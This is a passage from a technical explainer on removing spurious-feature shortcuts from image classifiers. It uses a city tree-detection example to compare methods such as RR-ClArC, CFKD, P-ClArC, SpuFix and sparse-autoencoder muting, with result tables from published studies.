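If people have outlined the permitted content, developers can penalise the network for responding to anything else. A method called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = label loss + *λ* × Σ (∂(log *P*₀ + log *P*₁) / ∂*x*ᵢ)²

The sum runs over the pixels *x*ᵢ outside the permitted region, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities of the two labels, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, GradMask, uses the difference between the labels' raw scores instead of the log probabilities.

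These penalties apply equally to using cars as evidence and using them to correct for glare. The best classifier in the glare example has a gradient of −1 on the car region. The penalty squares the gradient, so it discourages this permitted correction as much as a weight of +1.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether such penalties improve predictions by improving attribution. They also proposed ActDiff, an alternative that shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any resulting change in the representation. As a control, they trained a network on the shuffled images alone.

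The first experiment used 500 artificial images. The networks had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two, but the position of a box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. The standard network had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images from different classes in the wrong order. The penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, although training with RRR and GradMask was unstable. On these images, networks with better attribution also made better predictions.

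They then used chest X-rays. For one target, an enlarged heart, 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one hospital collection and 10% from another. For pneumonia, 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test sets reversed both links. The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the permitted region and the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect match:

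| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff improved pneumonia detection the most, even though its attribution overlapped less with the permitted region than the standard network's. For the heart, the control had the highest AUC but much less overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. Across all the networks trained on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC.

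They suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the permitted region that also occurs outside it, and that the permitted region may contain confounders. The attribution maps could also be wrong, as they were in the watermark experiments. The datasets were small and the reversals extreme, so the relationship might be stronger elsewhere. But a better-looking map does not prove that one of these penalties worked.

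The methods can also worsen performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When the hospital no longer predicted an enlarged heart, standard training had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.63 for ActDiff. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.76 and 0.60.

### Concept vectors

A penalty can also apply to a concept vector, a direction in the representation along which images with a feature differ from images without it. This penalty can correct for features that have no outline, such as brightness.

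Researchers often train a linear classifier to detect the feature and use its weights as the vector. However, the weights that best detect a feature may not match how the feature changes the representation.

In the glare example, suppose the representation consists of two readings, the brightness of the leaf region and of the car region. If parked cars add a glare of 2 to both, the true direction is (2, 2). But the first reading also varies with the foliage, so a linear classifier for cars would use only the second, and its weights would point along (0, 1).

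The covariance form avoids this problem:

*h* = Σ (*a* − *ā*)(*t* − *t̄*)

Here *a* is a photograph's representation, *t* is 1 if the photograph shows cars and 0 otherwise, and *ā* and *t̄* are their averages. Dividing *h* by Σ (*t* − *t̄*)² changes only its length and gives the average representation of photographs with cars minus the average representation of photographs without cars.

Delzer and Bender explain that the photographs should all have the same target label, because otherwise the vector also includes the core feature. Suppose the tree signal in the training city is 3 on streets with trees and 1 on streets without. Its average is then 2.8 on streets with cars and 1.2 on streets without, so the vector for all the photographs would be (3.6, 2). Using only streets with trees gives the correct vector, (2, 2).

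In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested different vectors by adding a known feature to images and comparing each vector with the average change in the representation. They used a score where 1 means the same direction. In one network, covariance vectors scored above 0.9, while vectors from linear classifiers and other regression methods scored below 0.6.

### Penalising sensitivity along a concept vector

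Dreyer and colleagues use the vector in a method called RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. It retrains the layers after the representation, with this loss:

loss = label loss + *λ* × (∇ₐ[*m* · *f*(*a*)] · *h*)²

*f*(*a*) is the list of output scores, and *m* selects which to correct. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how the selected score changes with each number in the representation, and multiplying it by *h* gives the response to the feature. The earlier layers have to stay frozen because otherwise the feature's direction could change during training.

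In the glare example, the covariance vector is (1, 1) after scaling. A tree head with weights of 1 and 2 has a sensitivity of 1 + 2 = 3, so the penalty is 9*λ*. The head that corrects for glare has weights of 1 and −1, so its sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0 and it incurs no penalty, as the city wants. With the linear classifier's vector, (0, 1), the same head would have a sensitivity of −1 and incur a penalty.

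Setting *m* to 1 for the tree score and 0 for the parking score restricts the correction to trees. Dreyer and colleagues tested this kind of selection on ImageNet, after adding timestamps to photographs in the fish class "tench". RR-ClArC taught the network to ignore timestamps when recognising tench but preserved its accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which depend on similar features. Two related methods that change the representation for every class reduced accuracy on those classes.

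The researchers compared correction methods on four datasets with three network designs. For one network that judged bone age, the spurious feature was extra brightness. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened images from 49.8% to 77.7% without lowering it on ordinary images. RRR left accuracy on brightened images at 49.8%, because the only possible outline of the feature was the whole image. RR-ClArC was the most accurate method on images with the spurious feature in every experiment, but its accuracy on ordinary images sometimes fell, by up to 5.5 points. One likely reason is that the vector also captured some useful information.

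### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) replaces labels for the suspect feature with an expert's judgement of the target:

1. Train an image generator on the available photographs.
2. Use it to change each photograph just enough to alter the classifier's answer, while keeping the result realistic.
3. Ask an expert whether the target has really changed.
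4. If it hasn't, add the new image to the training data with the original label. If it has, discard the image.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

For a treeless street without cars, the generator might add cars until the classifier predicts "trees". The expert sees that there are still no trees, so the image becomes another example of a treeless street with cars, one of the two rare groups. Nobody has to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on cars. The method can work even when the training data contains no mismatched photographs, whereas DFR and Group DRO would then have no examples of those groups to use.

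Delzer and Bender define feedback accuracy as the share of altered images in which the target really changed. It indicates progress and should approach 100% as the classifier's decisions come to match the expert's.

### How the methods compare on small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested these methods on five datasets, using very little data. Three were the red squares, the breast tissue and the watermarked portraits labelled for smiling. The fourth contained celebrity portraits labelled for blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The fifth contained 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, labelled by stage of growth. The stage depends on a follicle's layers of cells, but large follicles were usually at the later stage, so size was the spurious feature.

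Each of the first four datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the feature's two values, and 98% of the other class had the same value. These eight versions and the follicle dataset made nine settings. Each of the eight versions had 1,000 images, with eight from each rare group in the training set and two in the validation set.

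Every method started from the same faulty network in each setting. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, for the case where the researchers supplied the true group labels:

| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
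| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Breast tissue, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
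| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. Its clear failure was on the asymmetric breast tissue, where average group accuracy didn't improve, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, and DFR had the best average. The researchers couldn't tell from the generated tissue images what had gone wrong, partly because judging them takes expert knowledge; generated street images would be easier for a city to check.

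The comparison gave CFKD an advantage because Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods did not have. A person would have had to judge up to 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 originals. Bender also helped develop CFKD, although the comparison includes the setting where it failed.

DFR, however, was at a disadvantage. It works best on photographs that the network has not seen, but the researchers reused training images to give every method the same data. In most settings these were 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and there was little to learn from. The larger follicle set had 372 images, of which the network classified only 81.6% correctly, and there DFR raised average group accuracy by about 10 points. Group DRO had a similar problem,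 because developers normally use it from the start of training, and here it was applied to a network that had already memorised its data.

These results are therefore compatible with the high Waterbirds scores for DFR and Group DRO. Adding new examples or penalising a known direction seems to help more than reweighting existing examples when each rare group has only eight images, but the simpler methods may be enough with hundreds of examples.

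### When nobody has labelled the groups

The results in the table depend on having the spurious feature labelled in every image. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels with spectral relevance analysis, which clusters attribution maps. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually marked the clusters by hand on a plot. Even then, they could not get usable labels in four of the nine settings, including both versions of the blond hair dataset.

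Poor labels can make a corrected network less accurate than the original. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy was 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with labels from clustering, lower than the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Mislabelled images distort the concept vector and make it harder to choose good settings, which was already unreliable with only two validation images from each rare group. CFKD avoids this problem because it doesn't need group labels.

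Two recent methods need neither group labels nor an expert. In the first, *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), the network learns which parts of an image to ignore. *AIM* adds small modules at several stages of a convolutional network. Each module marks every cell of the feature grid at its stage as 1 (keep) or 0 (discard), and the classifier uses only the kept cells. The modules learn from the ordinary target labels. An optional loss term, (*r* − *τ*)², pushes the share of kept cells, *r*, towards a chosen value *τ*, such as 25%.

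The best version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 92.7% on the usual version of Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. On a harder version, where the background always matches, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 78.1%.

It is less clear why this works. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network limited to a few regions will keep the ones that generalise best. But when the background always matches the bird, the network can fit the training labels using either one. The networks may have kept the bird because earlier training on ImageNet had made birds easy to recognise, or because a bird fits into a few cells better than a landscape does. Neither advantage would necessarily apply to trees and cars, since a car is compact and a tree often isn't.

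Attribution on the bird again did not always rise with accuracy. One version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy on the 95% dataset from 81.6% to 90.7%, but the share of Grad-CAM attribution on the bird fell from 68% to 63%. Most other versions improved both.

The second method uses the network's own mistakes to find the groups. Garg and colleagues call it a neural classification tree:

1. Train a network on the target labels.
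2. Within each class, send the photographs it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch.
3. Train a separate head for each branch, and split the branches again if a check on the validation set supports it.
4. For a new photograph, use the class of the branch with the highest score.

This relies on simplicity bias. If the first network answers mainly from the cars, most of its mistakes will be on mismatched streets. Let *ρ* be the share of matched photographs and *ε* the share of photographs, in every group, on which the network's answer differs from what the cars suggest. The share of mismatched photographs among the mistakes is then

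(1 − *ε*)(1 − *ρ*) ÷ [*ερ* + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *ρ*)]

With *ρ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.02, mismatched streets make up 84% of the mistakes but only 10% of the photographs. If the network relies less strictly on cars and *ε* is 0.2, the share of mistakes falls to 31%, and the hard branch consists mostly of ordinary streets that the network got wrong for other reasons.

On Waterbirds, the hard branch for landbirds received 82% of the landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for standard training, but it was a few points below Group DRO and DFR. On blond-hair classification, worst-group accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 40.3% for standard training. The method did no better than standard training on a set of handwritten digits where one digit was rare.

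Garg and colleagues warn that the split fails when the mismatched images are easy to learn. The split would also fail if the network memorised its training images. The network for the red squares made no mistakes on its training images, so its hard branches would have been empty.

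## Correcting a deployed classifier without retraining it

The city may have to leave the weights of the deployed tree classifier unchanged because it has lost the training photographs, a supplier owns the network, or other departments depend on the network for other targets. The city may still be able to change the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a photograph. Without access to the activations, it can only change the photographs it sends in or what it does with the answers.

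### Projecting out the cars

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, takes the part of each representation that indicates cars and replaces it with the average for photographs without cars:

1. Compute the concept vector for cars, as for RR-ClArC, and scale it to a length of 1. Call it *v*.
2. Average the representations of photographs without cars. Call the average *z*.
3. For each new photograph, measure how far its representation *a* lies from *z* in the direction *v*.
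4. Subtract that amount and pass the result to the unchanged head.

As a formula, this is

corrected *a* = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − *z*)] × *v*

The projection takes little compute, and Delzer and Bender insert it into the network as an extra layer. But its effect depends heavily on which vector is projected out. In the earlier glare example, the head subtracts the car region's brightness from the leaf region's, so a treeless street with a leaf reading of 3 and a car reading of 2 scores 1. Projecting out the true direction of the glare, (1, 1), shifts both readings by the same amount, so the score stays at 1. The weights of a linear car detector point along (0, 1) instead. Projecting out that direction sets the car reading to 0, its value on streets without cars, and the score rises to 3, the same as for a street with trees. Using the detector's weights would therefore cause the error that the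 head had learned to avoid.

### Damage to other signals

P-ClArC can do harm even when *v* is correct, because it relies on all other features being at right angles to *v*, which is often untrue. Suppose the car direction is (0.6, 0.8), a full-grown tree adds a signal of (1, 0), and *z* is zero. The tree signal has a component of 0.6 along the car direction, so the projection subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The remaining signal has length 0.8, a fifth less than before, and points in a different direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that if two directions of length 1 have overlap *ρ* (here 0.6), the squared length that remains is 1 − *ρ*².

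Suppose the tree head uses only the first number and answers "trees" when it is above 0.5. The parking head multiplies the second number by 1.25, which makes its score 1 for a car and 0 for a tree. The projection changes their scores as follows:

| Content | Tree score before | Tree score after | Parking score before | Parking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-grown tree | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.6 |
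| Young tree (signal of 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Parked car | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier no longer answers "trees" when it sees only cars, as the city wanted, but it now misses the young tree. The parking head relied on cars as evidence, but its score is now the same with and without a car, and trees lower it.

A slanted projection can protect the tree signal. In this example, it would subtract 0.75 times the second number from the first, then set the second to 0. A tree would still give (1, 0), and a car would give (0, 0). However, the projection also amplifies some other content, including noise, by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − *ρ*²). That factor is 1.25 here, but it would be 3.2 if the overlap were 0.95.

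*LEACE* (2023) derives a projection, usually oblique, that removes the linear information about a feature while changing the representations as little as possible. It does not take the target label into account. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the covariance between the representation and a chosen label, such as "trees", must stay exactly the same. Neither method can help a parking head that has to use the same corrected representations, because both remove the information it needs.

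Concept vectors sometimes overlap only because their features often appear together in the images used to estimate them. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) adjust a set of concept vectors together, penalizing any overlap between them. They tested this on a classifier for blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp vector helped slightly on portraits with timestamps but clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both.

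The adjustment cannot help if the network's representations of the features overlap. In the example, making the car vector perpendicular to the tree signal would change it to (0, 1). The projection would then leave the tree signal intact, but also leave 0.6 of the car signal in the first number, which the tree head uses.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this conflict by applying the projection only to some images. Its example is a classifier that uses hurdles to recognise horses. The direction for hurdles may overlap with the direction for stripes, which are a shortcut for horses but valid evidence for zebras. The correction should therefore apply when the classifier predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra".

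The correction can be conditional on the predicted class, on a separate detector finding the artefact, or on both. It could also depend on an attribution map that gives the artefact high relevance, or on an expert's judgement. The network processes the image once, software checks the condition, and if the condition holds, the later layers run again on the corrected representation.

The researchers tested the first two conditions and their combination on three datasets. Two contained computer-generated birds. In one of these, they put a green box into a third of the training images of one species and gave those images the label of the other species, so the network learned that the box means the second species. In the other, up to ten background objects appeared in half of the images of one species out of ten. The third dataset was ISIC 2019, with plasters, skin markings and light reflections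 as artefacts. The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ResNet18, on images without artefacts:

| When the correction applies | Birds, green box | Birds, ten objects | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1% | 3.6% | 61.0% |
| For the affected predicted class | 40.1% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| When a detector finds the artefact | 97.6% | 92.6% | 83.0% |
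| When both conditions hold | 97.6% | 93.3% | 83.0% |

Applying the correction to every image did severe damage. Applying it only when a condition held prevented nearly all of that damage in most cases, but the class condition for the green box was an exception. The box's direction overlapped with the features of the second species, and the condition held for every clean bird of that species, so the correction caused many of them to be misclassified.

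A condition limits the damage from a projection, but it can't fix a projection that fails to remove the spurious feature's effect. On birds with the green box, the detector condition raised ResNet18's accuracy from 12.1% to 97.0%. With the other two architectures, the projection failed to remove the box's effect with or without a condition. In the skin images, the share of attribution on the artefacts often fell only modestly, which suggests that one direction did not capture all of the network's dependence on them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that repeats the projection with new directions so that the feature cannot be recovered from the directions that remain, though each extra projection may also remove more useful signal.

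Errors in the condition that triggers the correction matter most when the artefact is common. Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every skin image in a test set. A VGG16 network's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% when every image was corrected, 47.7% with the class condition and 27.6% with the detector. The detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but it had been trained on natural reflections and may have missed many of the pasted ones. With the other two network designs, the class condition gave the best results, and correcting every image did worse than correcting none.

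The city can resolve the conflict between trees and parking more simply because each target has its own head. It can send the corrected representation to the tree head and the original to the parking head. *TextCAM* (2025) describes a similar design for a shape classifier that relies on colour. The software suppresses the numbers that mostly encode colour just before the unchanged shape head, so a separate colour head could still use the original numbers. The young tree would still be at risk, so the city could also restrict the correction to photographs in which a detector finds cars.

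### Capping the contribution to one class

SpuFix, the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, leaves the representation alone and corrects the score of the affected class. Once people have marked some of the class's neural principal components as spurious, SpuFix subtracts their positive contributions, *α*, from the score:

corrected score = score − Σ max(*α*, 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components of that class. In the earlier example of a street full of cars, the car component contributed 2 to the tree score. If that score is 5, SpuFix reduces it to 3. The parking head's score doesn't change.

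SpuFix also works on classifiers other than the one in which people found the components. For each spurious component, the software looks for the direction in the new classifier that varies most closely with it across the training images of the class. This needs those images but no new labels. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the error rate on Spurious ImageNet, the test set of photographs with only the spurious feature:

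| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 37.0% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 11.8% | 9.3% |

The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Part of that loss is harmless, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often cropped out of the test image, and the network had been right only because of the object's surroundings. None of the stronger classifiers lost more than 0.1 points, but they also gained much less. The robust network's large gain is probably overstated, since the researchers used the same components to collect the test photographs.

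SpuFix corrects false positives caused by a spurious feature, but not false negatives caused by its absence. For example, a classifier that uses cars as a signal for trees would stop mistaking cars for trees. But a street with trees and no cars may have a negative car contribution, which SpuFix leaves in place, so the classifier would still miss those trees.

### Muting features in a sparse autoencoder

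An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is long and training keeps most of its numbers at or near zero for any one input, so each number tends to represent a single recognisable feature.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to separate spurious features from core features that share the same neurons:

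1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's representations of the training images.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for the spurious feature, and compute their codes.
3. Correlate each number in the code with the presence of the spurious feature.
4. For every new image, set the 1% of numbers with the highest correlations to zero.
5. Reconstruct the representation from the altered code and pass it to the unchanged head.

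They tested this on skin images, where coloured plasters appeared in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones, and on Waterbirds. The comparison is with DFR, which retrains the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Autoencoder, 25 | Autoencoder, 200 | DFR, 25 | DFR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
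| ResNet50, skin | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |

With ResNet50, 25 labels per group were enough for almost the full benefit, and average group accuracy on the skin images also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%. The method worked less well with AlexNet, an older design, and did worse than DFR when AlexNet was used on Waterbirds. It does not need labels from every group. ResNet50 still reached 74.3% with only benign images, 25 with a plaster and 25 without. A city could therefore try the method with 50 photographs of streets with trees, 25 with cars and 25 without.

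Switching off ordinary neurons is simpler but seems to achieve less. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a skin lesion classifier because they responded to plasters, rulers or red skin. Adding red colour to the images still lowered accuracy on benign lesions by more than 20%, and only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive. Le and colleagues saw a similar result when they disconnected the neurons that responded most to coloured patches.

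### Corrections in earlier layers

The methods so far act near the end of the network, but in *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) remove a direction throughout a vision transformer. To find the direction, they take the common group's average activations within one class (such as landbirds on land) and subtract the rare group's (landbirds on water). For every new image, they then set the activations' component along that direction to zero instead of to a clean average.

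Removing a single direction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.5% to 76.5%, and removing a separate direction for each layer and position raised it to 84.0%. On another dataset, where the target was a person's gender and the spurious feature was age, removing separate directions lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 47.1%, while removing the best single direction raised it to 79.7%. Developers therefore need labelled images from every group to find out which version is safe.

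A correction can also target the place in the photograph where the cars are. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, investigated how deep in the network this still works. They ran a classifier on an image with a misleading cue and on the same image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the numbers at the cue's location with those from the second run, and measured the share of the cue's effect that this removed:

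share = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

If the tree score is 3 with cars and 1 without them, and a replacement lowers it from 3 to 1.5, the replacement removes 1.5 of the 2-point difference, a share of 75%. In 86% to 93% of cases, the share dropped to a low level and stayed there, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations, so replacing the numbers at the original location had little effect.

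Their correction, Evidence Reset, uses a small extra network to choose a layer before that point, and another to fill in the area the cue occupies based on its surroundings. The classifier's weights stay fixed. On UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a second object are spurious, Evidence Reset raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 77.3%, compared with 68.9% for Group DRO. However, it used more information than Group DRO. Its extra networks trained on matched images with and without the cue, and it needs an outline of the cue in every new image.

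A fixed outline of the suspect region is enough if that region is always in the same place. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of regions that OSCAR had identified as shortcuts. This clearly helped on cropped celebrity portraits but only modestly on chest X-rays, perhaps because the target disease, fluid around the lungs, appears in different places. Street photographs would be harder still because their layout varies more.

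Several recent methods correct CLIP and similar models, which classify an image by comparing it with written labels. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits each representation into 50 concepts and uses text descriptions to identify the spurious ones. Removing those improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% and raised accuracy on wildlife-camera photographs from 6.2% to 18.8%, which is still low. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the best results so far for correcting such models at prediction time on two face datasets. *SegDebias* (2025) uses segmentation to redirect the model's attention to the relevant region, without labels for the spurious feature. A city that classifies its streets with CLIP could try these methods before collecting labels.

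### Masking or cropping the photograph

If a supplier gives the city only the classifier's answers, the city can still edit the photographs before it sends them. Masking works well for a watermark in a fixed corner because the city can cover the same area in every photograph. Masking cars requires a detector to find them, and the masks can hide part of a tree or leave traces that affect the prediction.

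Wang and Lu compared Evidence Reset with removing the cue from the input:

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: cue agrees with label | UrbanCars: worst group | UrbanCars: cue agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Cue removed from the input | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Removing the cue from the input made the classifier much more accurate on the worst group but less accurate on ordinary images. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the cue had helped the classifier label those images correctly. But Evidence Reset reduced accuracy on them much less, so editing the input probably caused part of the loss.

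Cropping keeps the object and discards its surroundings. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) use a small vision transformer to find the most prominent part of an image and pass only that crop to an unchanged classifier. They chose a small model because they found that small self-supervised transformers focus on the main object better than large ones. With CLIP as the classifier, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 46.9% to 64.5%. But on images of eight kinds of animal in unfamiliar surroundings, worst-class accuracy fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

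The small model isn't given the target when it chooses the crop. That works for a bird in the middle of a picture, but in a street photograph the most prominent object could be a parked car. The city would need to crop around the trees, and software that could reliably find them would make the tree classifier mostly unnecessary.

The city can edit the input without harming the parking answer by running the classifier twice on each photograph, once on a masked copy for the tree answer and once on the original for the parking answer.

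### Abstaining and asking a person

The city could also ignore the classifier's low-confidence answers, or send those photographs to a person. This helps with blurred or ambiguous photographs, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut often makes mistakes with high confidence.

The earlier classifier, which uses both trees and cars, is right on 96% of matched streets and 70% of mismatched ones. On the training city's 1,000 photographs, it makes 36 mistakes on matched streets and 30 on mismatched streets. Suppose it has low confidence whenever its answer differs from the answer it would give from the cars alone. That happens in 106 photographs: the 36 matched streets it gets wrong and the 70 mismatched streets it gets right. If a person classifies all 106 correctly, accuracy rises to 100% on matched streets but stays at 70% on mismatched ones, because the person never sees the 30 mistakes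 that the cars caused. If the classifier instead abstained on the 106, every answer it still gave on mismatched streets would be wrong.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found, on five image and text datasets, that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the models abstained more. Abstaining helped all the groups when the models had been trained to have similar accuracy in every group, so it is more useful after a correction than in place of one.

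How well referral works also depends on the person who decides the referred cases. In the procedure that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) studies, this person does not see the model's prediction, so a wrong prediction cannot influence them, but they also get no help from the model. If most referrals come from one under-represented group, that group also bears most of the human errors and delays.

The city would do better to refer images whose answer changes when the cars are masked than those with low confidence. This would catch many treeless streets that the classifier labels "trees" because of their cars. It would not catch streets where the classifier misses the trees because there are no cars, since there is nothing to mask. For those, the city could refer a share of the "no trees" answers on streets without cars.

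### Choosing a method

Which method fits depends mainly on how much of the network the city can reach, how many targets share it, and what labels are available:

| Access | Targets served | Labels available | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | One | None, if the feature has a fixed place or a detector can find it | Mask or crop the photographs |
| Answers only | Several | The same | Mask a copy for the affected target and send the original for the others |
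| Answers and confidence | Any number | None | Refer doubtful cases to a person, in addition to another correction |
| Representation | One | Examples with and without the feature | P-ClArC, if accuracy on clean photographs holds up |
| Representation | Several, with separate heads | The same | P-ClArC for the affected head only |
| Representation | Many classes in one head | The same, plus a reliable condition | Reactive correction |
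| Representation, last-layer weights and training images of the class | Many classes in one head | People's judgement of which components are spurious | SpuFix |
| Representation and training images | One, or several with separate heads | About 25 images with the feature and 25 without, from one class | Sparse autoencoder |
| All layers | One | Matched images with and without the feature, and an outline in every new image | Evidence Reset |

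## Checking a correction before and after release

A correction that stops the tree classifier from relying on cars could also damage the parking answer, or leave the tree answer more exposed to some other spurious feature. Before releasing the corrected version, the city should run it and the old version on the same labelled photographs and compare:

- the accuracy on each group, such as "trees, no cars"
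- the accuracy of every other target and class that the network serves, also by group
- the accuracy with and without other suspect features, including those the correction did not aim at

The last check multiplies the number of groups. If the city suspects that both cars and watermarks are spurious features, the tree target has eight groups instead of four.

### The Whac-A-Mole study

Correcting one shortcut can make a classifier do worse on images where another shortcut gives the wrong answer. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset, in which a classifier must label a car's body type as "urban" (such as a sedan) or "country" (such as a pickup truck). Each picture also has a town or country background and a second object beside the car, such as a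 fire hydrant or a cow.

The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is only 20 pictures. The table shows accuracy on the training mixture, and how many points lower it is when one or both cues mismatch:

| Training method | Training mixture | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
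|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the loss on pictures with a mismatched object, and correcting for the object alone doubled the loss on pictures with a mismatched background. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this, because it is measured on pictures where both cues mismatch, and the background correction raised accuracy on those from 28.4% to 39.5%.

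Methods that infer the groups from a network's mistakes had the same problem. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. The networks learned the background before the object, so the result depended on how long the first network trained. When it made one pass through the data, the final classifier lost 8.1 points on mismatched backgrounds and 13.3 on mismatched objects. When it made two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

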